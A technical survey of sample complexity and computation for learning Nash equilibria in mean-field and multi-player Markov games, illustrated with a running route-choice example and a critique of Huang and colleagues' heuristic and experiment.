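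*Robustness and Approximation of Discrete-time Mean-field Games under Discounted Cost Criterion* (Aydın and Saldi, 2023) proves that, as a sequence of wrong models approaches the true mean-field game, their equilibria converge to the true equilibrium. The proof assumes that the true game has a unique equilibrium and that an iterative solution method converges in every model. The result does not give the size of the error for a given wrong model.

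### Planning for the worst model

A more cautious learner can plan for a set of possible models. In a robust mean-field game, each agent maximizes its return under the worst transition probabilities in an uncertainty set. *Markov-Nash equilibria in mean-field games under model uncertainty* (2024) proves that equilibria exist when the horizon is finite, and that they are approximate equilibria, in the same worst-case sense, for a large finite population. Wang (2026), in *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches*, extends the theory to infinite horizons and gives an algorithm that converges under further conditions.

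The true model must still be in the uncertainty set, but this is easier to satisfy than realizability for a short list of models. In the route game, the set could contain every θ between 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case for a driver on A is always θ = 0.75, so the robust equilibrium is x = 2/5, where each driver expects to be on time with probability at least 0.70. If the true θ is 0.6, that bound holds, but the Nash gap is 0.036, which is larger than the gap at x = 1/2. Robust planning protects players' returns but does not necessarily produce a small Nash gap. To limit the gap instead, the learner could choose the policy that minimizes the largest gap over the interval, which is x ≈ 0.45, with a gap of at most 0.028.

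### Looser thresholds

Elimination can also allow for a wrong class by using a looser threshold. Li and Yang (2023) do this for one-player problems in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*. The radius of their confidence set has one part for random variation and another for ζ, the error of the closest model in the class. The second part grows with the square root of the number of episodes, because otherwise the learner would eventually have enough data to reject even the closest model.

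Over K episodes, the learner's total loss compared with the best policy is at most of order √K + Kζ, times factors for the horizon and the eluder dimension. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore falls as K grows, but only to a level proportional to ζ. The error ζ is an average over the states and actions that a policy reaches, so it can be small even when the model is badly wrong about situations that rarely occur.

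Li and Yang also handle the case in which the learner does not know ζ. The learner tries the values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, running four times as many episodes at each stage as at the one before. As long as the assumed value is at least the true one, the estimated returns change little between stages. If they change by more than the assumed error allows, the learner goes back to the previous policy. This test would not work directly for games, because a stable return does not show that a policy is an equilibrium. A version for games would have to monitor the estimated Nash gap.

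Other work makes similar changes. *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2021) and *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Surprise Bound* (2023) change only the parameter that sets the width of the confidence set in one-player methods that learn value functions. *Learning Two-Player Mixture Markov Games* (2022) widens its confidence bounds by an amount that grows with √t after t episodes, and its bound on total loss gains a term proportional to the number of episodes. The paper calls the resulting loss sublinear, which is true only if the misspecification shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

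No published theorem appears to cover the mean-field elimination algorithm when its model class is misspecified, and the 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues does not list misspecification among its directions for future work.

Part of the existing proof tolerates some model error. If rewards do not depend on the density and ε = 0.1, the learner accepts a bridge policy whose gap in a surviving model is at most 0.075. By the local alignment lemma, the true gap is then at most 0.1 as long as that survivor is within 0.0125 of the true model under this policy. A full proof would still need to show that elimination leaves such a survivor when every candidate is slightly wrong. The current threshold does not ensure this, because it grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, while the log-likelihood deficit of a slightly wrong candidate can grow in proportion to the data.

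In the route game, such a proof would give a useful guarantee even for the coarse list of four candidates. Every θ between 0.25 and 1 is within 0.125 of a candidate. If the learner knew that θ = 0.5 had survived because it was the closest candidate, the true value would lie between 0.375 and 0.625, where the policy x = 1/2 has a Nash gap of at most 0.031.

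## Games with several types of agents or a few distinct players

The mean-field results so far assume that all agents are interchangeable, but traffic mixes cars with trucks, and a market may consist of three large firms instead of thousands of small traders. If there are many agents of each type, the learner can rewrite the game as an ordinary mean-field game and run the elimination algorithm almost unchanged. If there are only a few players, each one affects what happens to the others, and the learner needs a model of what every combination of actions does.

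### Several types, each with many agents

A multi-type mean-field game has W types of agents. Each type has its own states, actions, transitions, rewards and policy, and its transitions and rewards may depend on the densities of all the types.

Suppose the route game has equally many cars and trucks, and a truck takes up three times as much road as a car. If a share x of the cars and a share y of the trucks use A, then A carries a fraction ℓ = (x + 3y)/4 of the traffic. Each driver on A is late with probability ℓ/2. On B, a car is late with probability (1 − ℓ)/2, and a truck with probability 0.1 more because of a steep hill. The two roads are equally good for cars at ℓ = 0.5 and for trucks at ℓ = 0.6, so no single policy for all drivers is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, every car takes B and 80% of the trucks take A, so ℓ = 0.6.

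Huang and colleagues reduce a game with several types of agents to one with a single type by adding the type to the state. For example, the state "on road A" becomes two states, "car on road A" and "truck on road A". Each action is also labeled with a type, and an agent keeps its type throughout the game. The new game has one population, with one density over the labeled states and one policy for all agents.

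The learner must restrict this policy so that agents in car states take only car actions and agents in truck states take only truck actions, because the original game does not define what happens when a car takes a truck's action. The elimination algorithm then runs as before, except that it searches only the restricted policies for population policies, deviations and the bridge policy. In each experiment, the learner assigns a policy to every type, picks one type, and observes a single agent of that type, which may deviate from the assigned policy.

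The combined density gives every type the same weight, 1/W, even if there are ten cars for every truck. This is harmless because the transitions can depend on each type's density separately. In the example, the factor of 3 in the formula for ℓ accounts for the size of the trucks, and a similar factor could account for their number.

The reduction does require more accuracy. In the combined game, an agent's return is the average of the returns of the W types, so the Nash gap is also an average. Suppose that all cars take B and all trucks take A. Then ℓ = 0.75, and a truck is late with probability 0.375 on A but only 0.225 on B. Trucks gain 0.15 by switching and cars gain nothing, so the gap in the combined game is 0.075. A learner that accepted any gap up to 0.1 would return this policy, although trucks can gain 0.15. To guarantee a gap of at most ε for every type, it must aim for ε/W in the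 combined game. The number of trajectories grows with the inverse square of the target, which gives the factor W² in the bound:

W² · H⁷ · (1 + L_r H)² · (dim₁ + … + dim_W) · log²(|M|/δ) / ε².

Here dim_w is the partial eluder dimension for type w. It is at most the number of that type's states times the number of its actions, up to logarithmic factors.

The bound grows faster with W than the factor W² alone, because the dimensions and the logarithms also add up over the types. The logarithms add up because a model of the whole game combines one model for each type, so |M| is the product of the sizes of the W classes. If all types have equally large classes and dimensions, the bound grows roughly as W⁵, so three types need about 243 times as many trajectories as one. It can grow even faster if rewards depend on the densities, because the definition of L_r for several types includes a factor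 of W.

### How large the population has to be

A mean-field equilibrium is exact only for infinitely many agents. With N agents, the share on each road fluctuates by chance, and an agent may gain by deviating from a policy that ignores the fluctuations. Suppose a driver on road A is late with probability 1/4 + |x − 1/2|, where x is the share of drivers on A, and a driver on road B is late with probability 1/4. The even split is a mean-field equilibrium. But if 100 drivers each toss a coin to choose a road, the share on A differs from 1/2 by about 0.04 on average. A driver on A is then late with probability of about 0.29, so a driver who always takes B instead of tossing a coin reduces the probability of being late by about 0.02. With 10,000 drivers, the reduction is about 0.002.

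This is the error of order 1/√N mentioned at the start. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, worked out how it depends on the length of the game. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can increase the difference between two densities when everyone follows the same policy. If N agents all play a mean-field equilibrium, the most that one of them can gain by deviating is at most of order

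H² · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) / √N.

For L = 1, this is H³/√N. For L above 1, it grows exponentially with H, because a chance imbalance at one step can cause a larger one at the next. With H = 20, the sum in parentheses is 20 for L = 1 and about 6,650 for L = 1.5, so reaching the same bound with L = 1.5 takes about 110,000 times as many agents.

The exponential growth is a real limit of the approximation. Yardim and colleagues construct a game with six states and two actions in which each agent starts on the left or the right with equal probability. The transitions magnify any imbalance between the sides, roughly fivefold every two steps. In the mean-field limit there is no imbalance, so the population stays evenly divided, and choosing both actions with equal probability is the only equilibrium. In a finite population, some imbalance is almost certain at the start, and after a number of steps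 proportional to log N, all the agents are on the same side at every second step. An agent can then gain an amount proportional to H by deviating from the mean-field equilibrium, unless N is at least of order 2ᴴ, which is about a million agents for 20 steps and about a trillion for 40.

Games without a final step have a similar problem. If a step never increases the difference between densities, the error is still of order 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of agents halves it. Without this condition, the error can shrink as slowly as N to the power −log₂(1/γ), where γ is the discount factor. Halving it can then take about 96 times as many agents for γ = 0.9, and about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many for γ = 0.99.

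With several types, each type must be large. A proposition by Huang and colleagues gives a sufficient number of agents per type. This number grows with W², the total number of states, and the square of ((1 + L_T)ᴴ − 1)/L_T. The last factor grows exponentially with H, although the 2024 bound on trajectories does not. Going from one type to three with equally many states multiplies the sufficient number per type by 27. A learner may therefore need only a moderate amount of data to solve the mean-field game, but the solution may be useless for the actual population.

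If the learner returns a policy with a mean-field gap of ε, its gap among N agents is at most ε plus this approximation error, and collecting more trajectories reduces only ε. The trajectories also come from a finite population, so even the true mean-field model fits them only approximately. The approximation is most reliable when the game is short or crowding has little effect on where agents go next. If the transitions do not depend on the density, L is at most 1.

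### Learning a model that is accurate under every policy

If there are only m players and each is different, we can't use a density to simplify the game. A model must give the probability of each next state for every state and joint action, where a joint action is a list of one action per player. If player i has A_i actions, there are A₁ × … × A_m joint actions.

Chen, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, study learning with a general model class. The learner first finds a model whose predictions are accurate under every joint policy, then returns an equilibrium of that model. If the model predicts every player's return to within e under every joint policy, an exact equilibrium of the model has a Nash gap of at most 2e in the true environment, by the same reasoning as in the local alignment lemma.

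The learner doesn't eliminate candidates. It gives them weights, which start out equal, and repeats the following steps T times.

1. Choose how to explore, and a provisional answer in the form of new weights on the candidates. The choice minimizes, in the worst case over true models and joint policies, the error of the provisional answer minus γ times the information that exploration is expected to give. Here γ is a parameter that the learner sets, not a discount factor.
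2. Play one game with a policy drawn from the chosen exploration policies.
3. Multiply each candidate's weight by the cube root of the probability it gave the observed trajectory. If rewards are unknown, also reduce the weights of candidates that predicted them badly.

At the end, the learner averages the provisional answers and returns the candidate closest to this average under the least favorable policy.

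In the route game, suppose that everyone takes A and the observed driver is late. The candidates θ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 each assigned this outcome probability θ. Their weights change from 0.25 each to about 0.19, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.30. Ordinary Bayesian updating would multiply the weights by the probabilities themselves and give 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

The smaller updates matter for the proof because ordinary updating guarantees only that the weighted average of the models predicts well, and an average can be right even when every model in it is wrong. For example, if the true chance of being late is 0.5, two equally weighted candidates that predict 0.25 and 0.75 are both wrong, but their average is right. With the smaller updates, each candidate that carries substantial weight must itself predict well under the policies the learner has tried.

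The error of the final model is at most

6 · C(γ) + 60γ · (log|M| + 2 log(2/δ)) / T

with probability at least 1 − δ. C(γ) is the smallest value that the learner can guarantee in step 1, for the least favorable weights. Chen, Mei and Bai call it the all-policy model-estimation version of the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of how well a learner can trade its current error against new information. If C(γ) is at most d/γ for some number d, the best choice of γ gives an error of about 38 · √(d · (log|M| + 2 log(2/δ))/T). The number of games needed is then proportional to d · log|M|/ε².

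Finding an equilibrium does not require a model that is accurate under every policy. In the earlier example with 20 candidates, model elimination with a bridge policy returns the even split without any trips, whereas learning an accurate model for every traffic level might require testing 19 windows. However, the accurate model could also be used for other purposes, such as computing the new equilibrium without more data if the city later introduced a toll.

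### Weights, penalties and the number of players

*On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) studies the equilibrium directly instead of the whole model. Its multi-agent decision-estimation coefficient replaces the model's error with the players' total gain from deviating. The learner looks for joint policies that either leave players little to gain from deviating or reveal a lot about which model is true. It can track the candidate models with weights similar to those above. The result is a Nash equilibrium or one of the weaker equilibria described below, depending on which deviations are counted.

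Foster and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds using this coefficient, but the gap between them is wider than for single-agent learning. They also show that no reasonable complexity measure of this kind can close the gap. This is because playing a joint policy does not show what the players could have gained by doing something else, the same difficulty that appeared with the third road, C. They prove that the multi-agent problem is equivalent to a single-agent problem in which the learner never observes its reward.

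*Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent RL* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps poorly fitting models in the class but gives them a penalty that grows as evidence accumulates. For each player and each deterministic joint policy, the learner finds the model that maximizes the player's predicted return minus this penalty. The maximized values form a payoff table, and the learner plays an equilibrium of that table in the next round. The number of rounds depends on log|M| and on the multi-agent decoupling coefficient, which bounds how large the prediction errors on new policies can be when the errors on earlier policies were small. The table is enormous, because a player with A actions and S states has A to the power SH deterministic policies.

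| Method | What happens to a model that fits poorly | Equilibrium returned | Effect of the number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Eliminated for good | Nash, in the mean-field limit | None on the number of trajectories |
| Chen, Mei and Bai | Loses weight | Nash or a weaker one | Enters through log\|M\| and the coefficient |
| Foster and colleagues | Can lose weight | Nash or a weaker one | Enters the same way; not exponential under extra conditions |
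| Xiong and colleagues | Receives a penalty | Nash or a weaker one | Enters the same way |

The number of players matters through log|M|. In an unrestricted class, each model needs a separate distribution for every joint action, so log|M| is roughly proportional to S² · H · A₁ × … × A_m. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and twenty have about a million. In a restricted class, log|M| can be small for any number of players, for example when three unknown parameters describe a market with twenty firms.

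The halving method might work here too. Once every other player's policy is fixed, each player faces a one-player problem with only A_i actions, so a version of the partial eluder dimension could be as small as S · (A₁ + … + A_m). However, the logarithm of the size of an unrestricted model class would still contain the product A₁ ⋯ A_m. Huang and colleagues suggest that their analysis may offer insights for general Markov games, but they do not extend the algorithm to those games.

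### Two players with opposite interests

The best-understood case is the two-player zero-sum game, in which one player wins what the other loses. In *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020) study a learner that has no list of candidate models and estimates all transition probabilities from observed frequencies. It computes upper and lower estimates of each state's value to the first player and plays policies based on both. The distance between the two estimates bounds the Nash gap. If the players have A and B actions, order H³SAB/ε² episodes are enough. The paper's lower bound is of order H³S(A + B)/ε². With 100 actions each, AB is 10,000 and A + B is 200, so the two bounds differ by a factor of 50. Both bounds assume rewards of up to 1 per step, whereas Huang and colleagues limit them to 1/H.

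A model takes a lot of memory because it stores a probability for every possible next state. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that uses no model and needs less memory, while matching the number of samples in the 2020 result.

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints*, Qiao and Wang (2024) show that a learner in a zero-sum game can eliminate policies instead of models. The learner can discard policies that clearly earn too little against the opponent's best reply. Over K episodes, the total loss compared with equilibrium play is at most of order √(H³S²ABK).

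This method is meant to change policies rarely, which is useful when, for example, each change means updating a fleet of robots. The learner plans its K episodes in about H + log log K batches and looks at the data only between batches. For a million episodes, log log K is about 2.6. In the mean-field algorithm, the population policy also changes rarely, at most 11 times for 1,024 candidate models, but the deviating agent may receive a new policy at every iteration.

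A learner can discard a model without discarding that model's equilibrium policy. In the route game, it may eliminate the model θ = 0.75 and still return its equilibrium, x = 2/5, if the gap is small enough in the remaining models. A learner that eliminates policies can also stop without knowing which model is true, but it needs a way to judge each policy on its own, and outside zero-sum games there usually isn't one. Suppose that two drivers both want to avoid sharing a road. Always taking A is then the best policy against a driver who always takes B and the worst against one who always takes A, so the learner can't discard it without knowing what the other driver will do.

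### Why weaker equilibria need less data

For more than two players, the simplest method is to sample every joint action in every state many times, then solve the game using the estimated probabilities. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call this the plug-in approach in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes a simulator that can start from any state, and it works for both Nash equilibria and the weaker coarse correlated equilibria. It needs about H³/ε² samples of each joint action per state and step, so the total number of samples grows with the product of the players' action counts.

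In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared signal may coordinate the players, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and follow another policy. Suppose two drivers each take road A or road B. They are always on time if they take different roads, and on time with probability 1/2 if they take the same one. A signal sends driver 1 to A and driver 2 to B in 80% of cases, and swaps their roads in the other 20%. Both drivers are always on time when they follow the signal, so neither can do better.

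This does not give a Nash equilibrium, because players in a Nash equilibrium randomize independently. If driver 1 independently takes A 80% of the time and driver 2 takes A 20% of the time, they meet 32% of the time, and each is on time with probability 0.84. Driver 1 could raise this to 0.90 by always taking A.

Coarse correlated equilibria can be learned without trying every joint action, whose number is the product of the players' action counts, because each player can learn separately. A player only needs to estimate how well each of its own actions does against what the others currently play, and shift toward the better ones. Standard rules for doing this leave the player with almost no regret on average, which means that no fixed action would have done much better over the whole history. If every player follows such a rule, the history of joint play is itself an approximate coarse correlated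 equilibrium, in which the signal is a past round picked at random and all players repeat what they did in that round.

Q-FTRL, an algorithm of this type, replaces the product of the action counts with their sum. The survey by Chen, Chi and colleagues compares it with the plug-in approach and a lower bound.

| Result | Order of the number of samples | Action factor for ten players with five actions each |
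|---|---|---|
| Plug-in approach, Nash or coarse correlated | H⁴ · S · (A₁ × … × A_m) / ε² | 9,765,625 |
| Q-FTRL, coarse correlated | H⁴ · S · (A₁ + … + A_m) / ε² | 50 |
| Lower bound | H⁴ · S · (largest A_i) / ε² | 5 |

These figures count single transitions, so an episode of H steps corresponds to H samples. Q-FTRL uses each player's current policy to decide where to sample next, rather than sampling all actions equally, which is often good enough in single-agent learning with a simulator. V-learning needs no simulator, and its bound depends on the action counts only through the largest one, but the bound grows faster with H.

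In two-player zero-sum games, the same approach yields Nash equilibria. Suppose player 1's return in the coarse correlated equilibrium of a one-step game is v. Player 1 cannot get more than v against player 2's overall mix of actions, and player 2 cannot push player 1 below v against player 1's overall mix. If the players draw from these mixes independently, without the signal, player 1 therefore still gets v and neither player can gain by deviating, so the two mixes form a Nash equilibrium. For games with several steps, Q-FTRL finds one with order H⁴SA/ε² samples if both players have A actions, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

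### Nash equilibria with more than two players

Sample bounds for Nash equilibria in general games still contain the product of the players' action counts. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* lists a model-based bound of H⁵ · S² · A₁ × … × A_m / ε² samples for games with any number of players. In the worst case, the number of samples must grow exponentially with the number of players, according to a 2016 result by Rubinstein cited in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025).

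Chen, Chi and colleagues conjecture that their lower bound for learning equilibria in Markov games, which contains only the largest action count, is tight. This is plausible for coarse correlated equilibria, but it cannot hold for Nash equilibria in all games with many players if Rubinstein's exponential lower bound applies.

A learner can avoid the exponential growth only if it has more information about the game, such as data from players who are already at an equilibrium. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* studies this case and explains that the exponential lower bound does not apply, because the data show what equilibrium play looks like.

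More often, the extra knowledge is about the game's structure. For example, agents of the same type are interchangeable in mean-field games, and one function tracks every player's gains in potential games. Players in a potential game can therefore approach an equilibrium by improving their own policies. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) covers potential games in which players see only part of the state and the dynamics are decoupled, meaning that each player's actions affect only its own state, while the players interact through their rewards.

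Each player runs the same algorithm at the same time and bases its decisions on a limited number of recent observations. After a number of rounds of order

κ² · H⁵ · N⁴ · A² / ε²,

at least one of the joint policies played so far is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability. N is the number of players, A the number of actions, and κ a constant that measures how well the players' exploration covers the states that other policies would reach. Going from ten players to twenty multiplies the number of rounds by 16 if κ stays the same. With two actions per player, it multiplies the number of joint actions by 1,024.

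The earlier version of the route game in which congestion affects only the rewards also fits this structure when there are only a few drivers. Such games always have a potential function if all drivers on a road are equally likely to be late.

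## Computing the steps in practice

The sample bounds count only trajectories and leave out the computation between experiments. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this computation takes exponential time in the 2024 algorithm, so they also designed a faster heuristic and tested it on games with three steps, 100 states and 50 actions. Such games are small by the standards of reinforcement learning but already far too large for the exact algorithm.

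### The costly steps

Comparing two candidate models takes little computation while the population policy is fixed. Finding the deviation on which their predictions differ most is then a one-player problem, in which an agent's reward is the difference between the two models' predictions of its next state. Dynamic programming solves this problem by working backward from the last step and recording the best action in every state, which takes a few million arithmetic operations per pair in the test games. With 200 candidates, there are 39,800 ordered pairs (order matters because the first model generates the trajectories), so comparing them all takes around 100 billion operations, or a few minutes on an ordinary computer.

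Choosing the population policy is much harder. A policy in the test games consists of 300 distributions over 50 actions, one for each state and step, so it has 14,700 free parameters. The learner has to find the policy under which the central model has the fewest neighbors. A small change to the policy usually leaves the number of neighbors unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, so the learner can't improve a policy gradually. Dynamic programming doesn't help either, because changing the policy at one step alters the densities, and therefore every candidate's predictions, at all later steps.

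The grid for the bridge policy is too large to compute. Two deterministic policies that differ anywhere are at distance 2 from each other, so no grid policy can be less than 1 away from both. Even a grid this coarse therefore needs a separate point for each deterministic policy, and there are 50³⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁵¹⁰.

Finally, the learner needs equilibria, either of the bridge model or of the last remaining candidate.

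### Why equilibria are hard to find in a known game

An equilibrium always exists under the assumptions of the 2024 paper, and a proposed one is easy to check because computing the Nash gap of a given policy is again a one-player problem. But finding an equilibrium can take too long. Computer scientists describe this kind of difficulty with the class PPAD, which contains the search problems that reduce to this one: given one end of a path in an exponentially large network, find another end of a path. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class reduces to it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists.

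Yardim and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of a known mean-field game is PPAD-complete, even when the game has only two steps and the transitions do not depend on the density. The rewards in their theorem combine population shares using arithmetic, maxima and minima, much like the congestion curves in the route game. The theorem concerns policies with a Nash gap of at most c/S, where c is a constant and S is the number of states, so it leaves open whether a fast algorithm could reach a fixed tolerance, such as 0.1, however many states there are.

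A second theorem covers rewards that are linear in the density, and its proof encodes a two-player game as a mean-field game. Half of the population starts in the role of player 1 and half in the role of player 2. At step 1, each agent chooses one of its player's actions and moves to a state that stands for that action. At step 2, it receives the action's expected payoff against the mix of actions in the other half. An equilibrium of the population is then an equilibrium of the two-player game. If each player has 50 actions, the mean-field game has 102 states. Here the tolerance ε is part of the input, so an algorithm with running time polynomial in 1/ε could still exist.

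The transitions in both theorems do not depend on the density, so a learner needs little data to learn the hard games. But even with full knowledge of them, it may be unable to find an equilibrium in a reasonable time. Fictitious play would find one if the rewards were monotone.

Games without a final step can be harder still. An equilibrium in such a game consists of a policy and a density that stays the same from one step to the next, and Yardim and colleagues showed that finding such a density is PPAD-complete even for a fixed policy. In a game with a final step, the learner can easily compute the densities one after another from the known starting distribution.

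General-sum Markov games with a few distinct players are no easier in the worst case. Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players and a single step, which is a special case of a Markov game. Yardim and colleagues, citing work by Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang from 2023, place Markov games with any number of players in the same class. If such a game has a final step, the learner can solve it backward from the end. At the last step, every state is a separate one-step game, and the equilibrium payoffs of these games become part of the payoffs at the step before. The learner therefore has to solve S · H one-step games, which is easy with linear programming if the players have exactly opposite interests and hard otherwise. This method fails for mean-field games because the rewards at the last step depend on the density, which depends on what agents did earlier.

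### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

PPAD-completeness alone does not determine how long the search must take. Some results give lower bounds on the time needed to find approximate Nash equilibria, but they assume an exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, the conjecture that the path problem takes time exponential in the length of its description. The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. It is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

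OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the ordinary exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. Computational Complexity's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives an exponent of order n · log log n / √(log n) for OpenAI's algorithm.

The effect on the PPAD version depends on its exact wording. The strictest wording, which requires 2ᶜⁿ steps, is now false because a 3-SAT formula can express the condition that a given node is another end of a path. The formula needs one variable for each bit of the node's name and a few for each gate of the circuits that describe the network, so the number of variables is proportional to n. A fast 3-SAT algorithm then finds such a node by fixing the variables one at a time.

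A weaker version of the assumption ignores logarithmic factors and requires only that the exponent be at least n divided by some power of log n. OpenAI's algorithm does not contradict this version, because its exponent is only slightly smaller than n. For n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, log log n / √(log n) is about 0.13 with logarithms to base 2, whereas 1/log n is 0.0001. Only lower bounds that need the strict version lose their assumption.

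The theorems of Yardim and colleagues assume neither hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't affect them. The refutation also doesn't speed up any actual search for equilibria. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

### The heuristic

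Huang and colleagues' heuristic assumes a Nash oracle and considers only the policies that the oracle returns for the candidate models. This avoids both the grid and the search over all policies. With 200 candidates, the heuristic considers at most 200 policies.

1. Call the Nash oracle once for each candidate, and store the equilibrium it returns.
2. Look for a remaining candidate whose equilibrium separates the class, meaning that no model has more than half of the remaining candidates as neighbors when the population plays that equilibrium. If there is one, have the population play it, eliminate candidates, and repeat this step with the shorter list.
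3. If there is none, count each candidate's neighbors under its own equilibrium, and pick the candidate with the most. Have the population play that candidate's equilibrium, and eliminate candidates.
4. If the chosen candidate survives, return its equilibrium. Otherwise go back to step 2.

During elimination, the deviating agent also tries only the equilibria of the candidate models. Step 3 replaces the construction of the bridge policy with a search for an equilibrium of a central model among the policies already computed, which are not guaranteed to include one.

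Not counting the oracle calls, the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the number of candidates |M| and the numbers of states, actions and steps. That is a large improvement, but the number of trajectories in the theorem grows only with log|M|. If a model has ten unknown parameters, each on a grid of 50 values, log|M| is only 39, but there are about 10¹⁷ candidates, too many for the learner to call the oracle once for each.

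The oracle itself must be a heuristic too, unless the candidates have some structure that makes equilibria easy to find. Huang and colleagues argue that this is the case when the models are smooth enough or monotone. In their experiments they used a simple rule that starts with any policy, computes the best reply to it, and moves the policy 2% of the way toward that reply:

π_new = 0.98 · π + 0.02 · (best reply to π).

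The rule repeats this until the Nash gap is at most 0.0005. Huang and colleagues observed that it reached good solutions in their games, but it can fail even in the route game. If θ = 0.5 and everyone starts on B, the best reply is A, so the share on A rises to 0.497, where the gap is 0.0016. The next step overshoots the equilibrium at 0.5 and takes the share to 0.507. The share then keeps jumping across 0.5 in steps of about 0.01, and the gap never falls below 0.0015. Smaller steps would solve the problem here, for example steps that shrink over time, as in fictitious play. The learner can detect such a failure because it can compute the gap.

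### Which guarantees the heuristic loses

The theorem for the exact algorithm does not apply to the heuristic, and Huang and colleagues do not prove another one for it. The heuristic can fail in two ways even when the oracle is perfect and the true model is among the candidates.

First, the learner may return a policy that is not an approximate equilibrium, because the deviating agent never tries the profitable deviation. This can happen in the route game with the third road, C, and three candidates. In the first two, which are nearly identical, C is on time half the time, and the even split between A and B is an equilibrium. At the even split, the third candidate makes the same predictions for A and B, but C is on time with probability 0.9. The third candidate has an equilibrium in which everyone takes A and nobody is late, perhaps because the city opens an extra lane when A is very busy.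 Suppose the oracle returns this equilibrium for the third candidate.

The first two candidates are neighbors under every policy, so no equilibrium separates the class. The learner therefore has the population play the even split. The observed driver either follows the even split or always takes A, and never tries C. All three candidates fit the data equally well, so none is eliminated and the learner returns the even split. If the third candidate is the true model, a driver could gain 0.15 by switching to C.

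This shortcut saves little computation in games as small as the test games, where dynamic programming can search all deviations for every pair of candidates. Restoring that search, with enough data for the elimination to finish, leaves only candidates that are close to the true model under the population's policy. By the local alignment lemma, the heuristic's output would then again be an approximate equilibrium of the true game.

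Second, a round may no longer halve the list, even with the search over deviations restored. In the earlier example of 20 candidates with separate windows, the exact algorithm returns the even split without any trips. But suppose each candidate has a second equilibrium inside its own window, and the oracle returns that one. When the population plays it, the other 19 candidates agree with each other, so the class never counts as separated. The chosen candidate's only neighbor is itself, so if it is wrong, the round eliminates only that candidate. The learner may need 19 such rounds.

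### The experiment

Huang and colleagues tested the heuristic on artificial games in which the probability of moving to state s′ is proportional to

|φ(s, a) · G(μ) ψ(s′)|.

Here φ(s, a) is a list of five numbers describing the current state and action, ψ(s′) is a list of five numbers describing the next state, and G(μ) is a five-by-five matrix that depends on the density. The learner knows φ and G but not ψ. Huang and colleagues used five classes with randomly generated φ and G, each containing 200 candidates with different versions of ψ. They ran five trials per class, picking the true model at random from the class each time. The target was a Nash gap of 0.001, with a permitted failure probability of 0.001.

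The number of remaining candidates fell quickly, and the learner used far fewer trajectories than the 5,000 state-action pairs. Huang and colleagues also tracked the worst Nash gap among the equilibria of the remaining candidates, which shows how badly the learner could do if it stopped early and played one of those equilibria. This gap shrank as the learner eliminated more candidates, and the learner ended with an approximate equilibrium.

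The theorem for the exact algorithm would require far more data than the experiment used. For H = 3 and ε = 0.001, the factor H⁷/ε² alone is about 2.2 billion, before multiplying by the dimension and the logarithms. The experiment is consistent with the theorem because the theorem has to cover the least favorable class. The way Huang and colleagues generated the candidates may explain why their class needed so much less data.

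The formula they give produces candidates with little in common, although they describe the candidates as small perturbations of the first one, which would be hard to tell apart. The ψ of every other candidate is a weighted average that gives a weight of at least 0.9 to a new random matrix and the rest to the first candidate's ψ. If the random entries follow a normal distribution, each observed transition roughly doubles the likelihood of the true model relative to a wrong one, on average. Eliminating a candidate requires a likelihood ratio of about 260 million in this setting, or 28 doublings. The algorithm uses one transition from each trajectory, so about 28 trajectories would eliminate a typical wrong candidate, and a hundred would very probably eliminate all 199. If the entries lie between 0 and 1 instead, the candidates' predictions are more alike, but a few hundred trajectories are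 still enough to eliminate a typical one.

In that case, the experiment hardly tests the choice of population policies, which is the main idea of the algorithm. The candidates disagree in almost every state whatever the population does, so a learner that picked population policies at random might have done just as well. Huang and colleagues did not compare the algorithm with such a learner, their own 2023 algorithm or any other method. The replacement for the bridge policy probably had no effect either, since it matters only when most candidates agree.

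A more demanding test would use model classes like the one in the three-model route game, where the candidates differ under only a few population policies. It could also leave the true model out of the class, or use data from a real system or an established simulator. Huang and colleagues have published their code, so others could run such tests with few changes to it.
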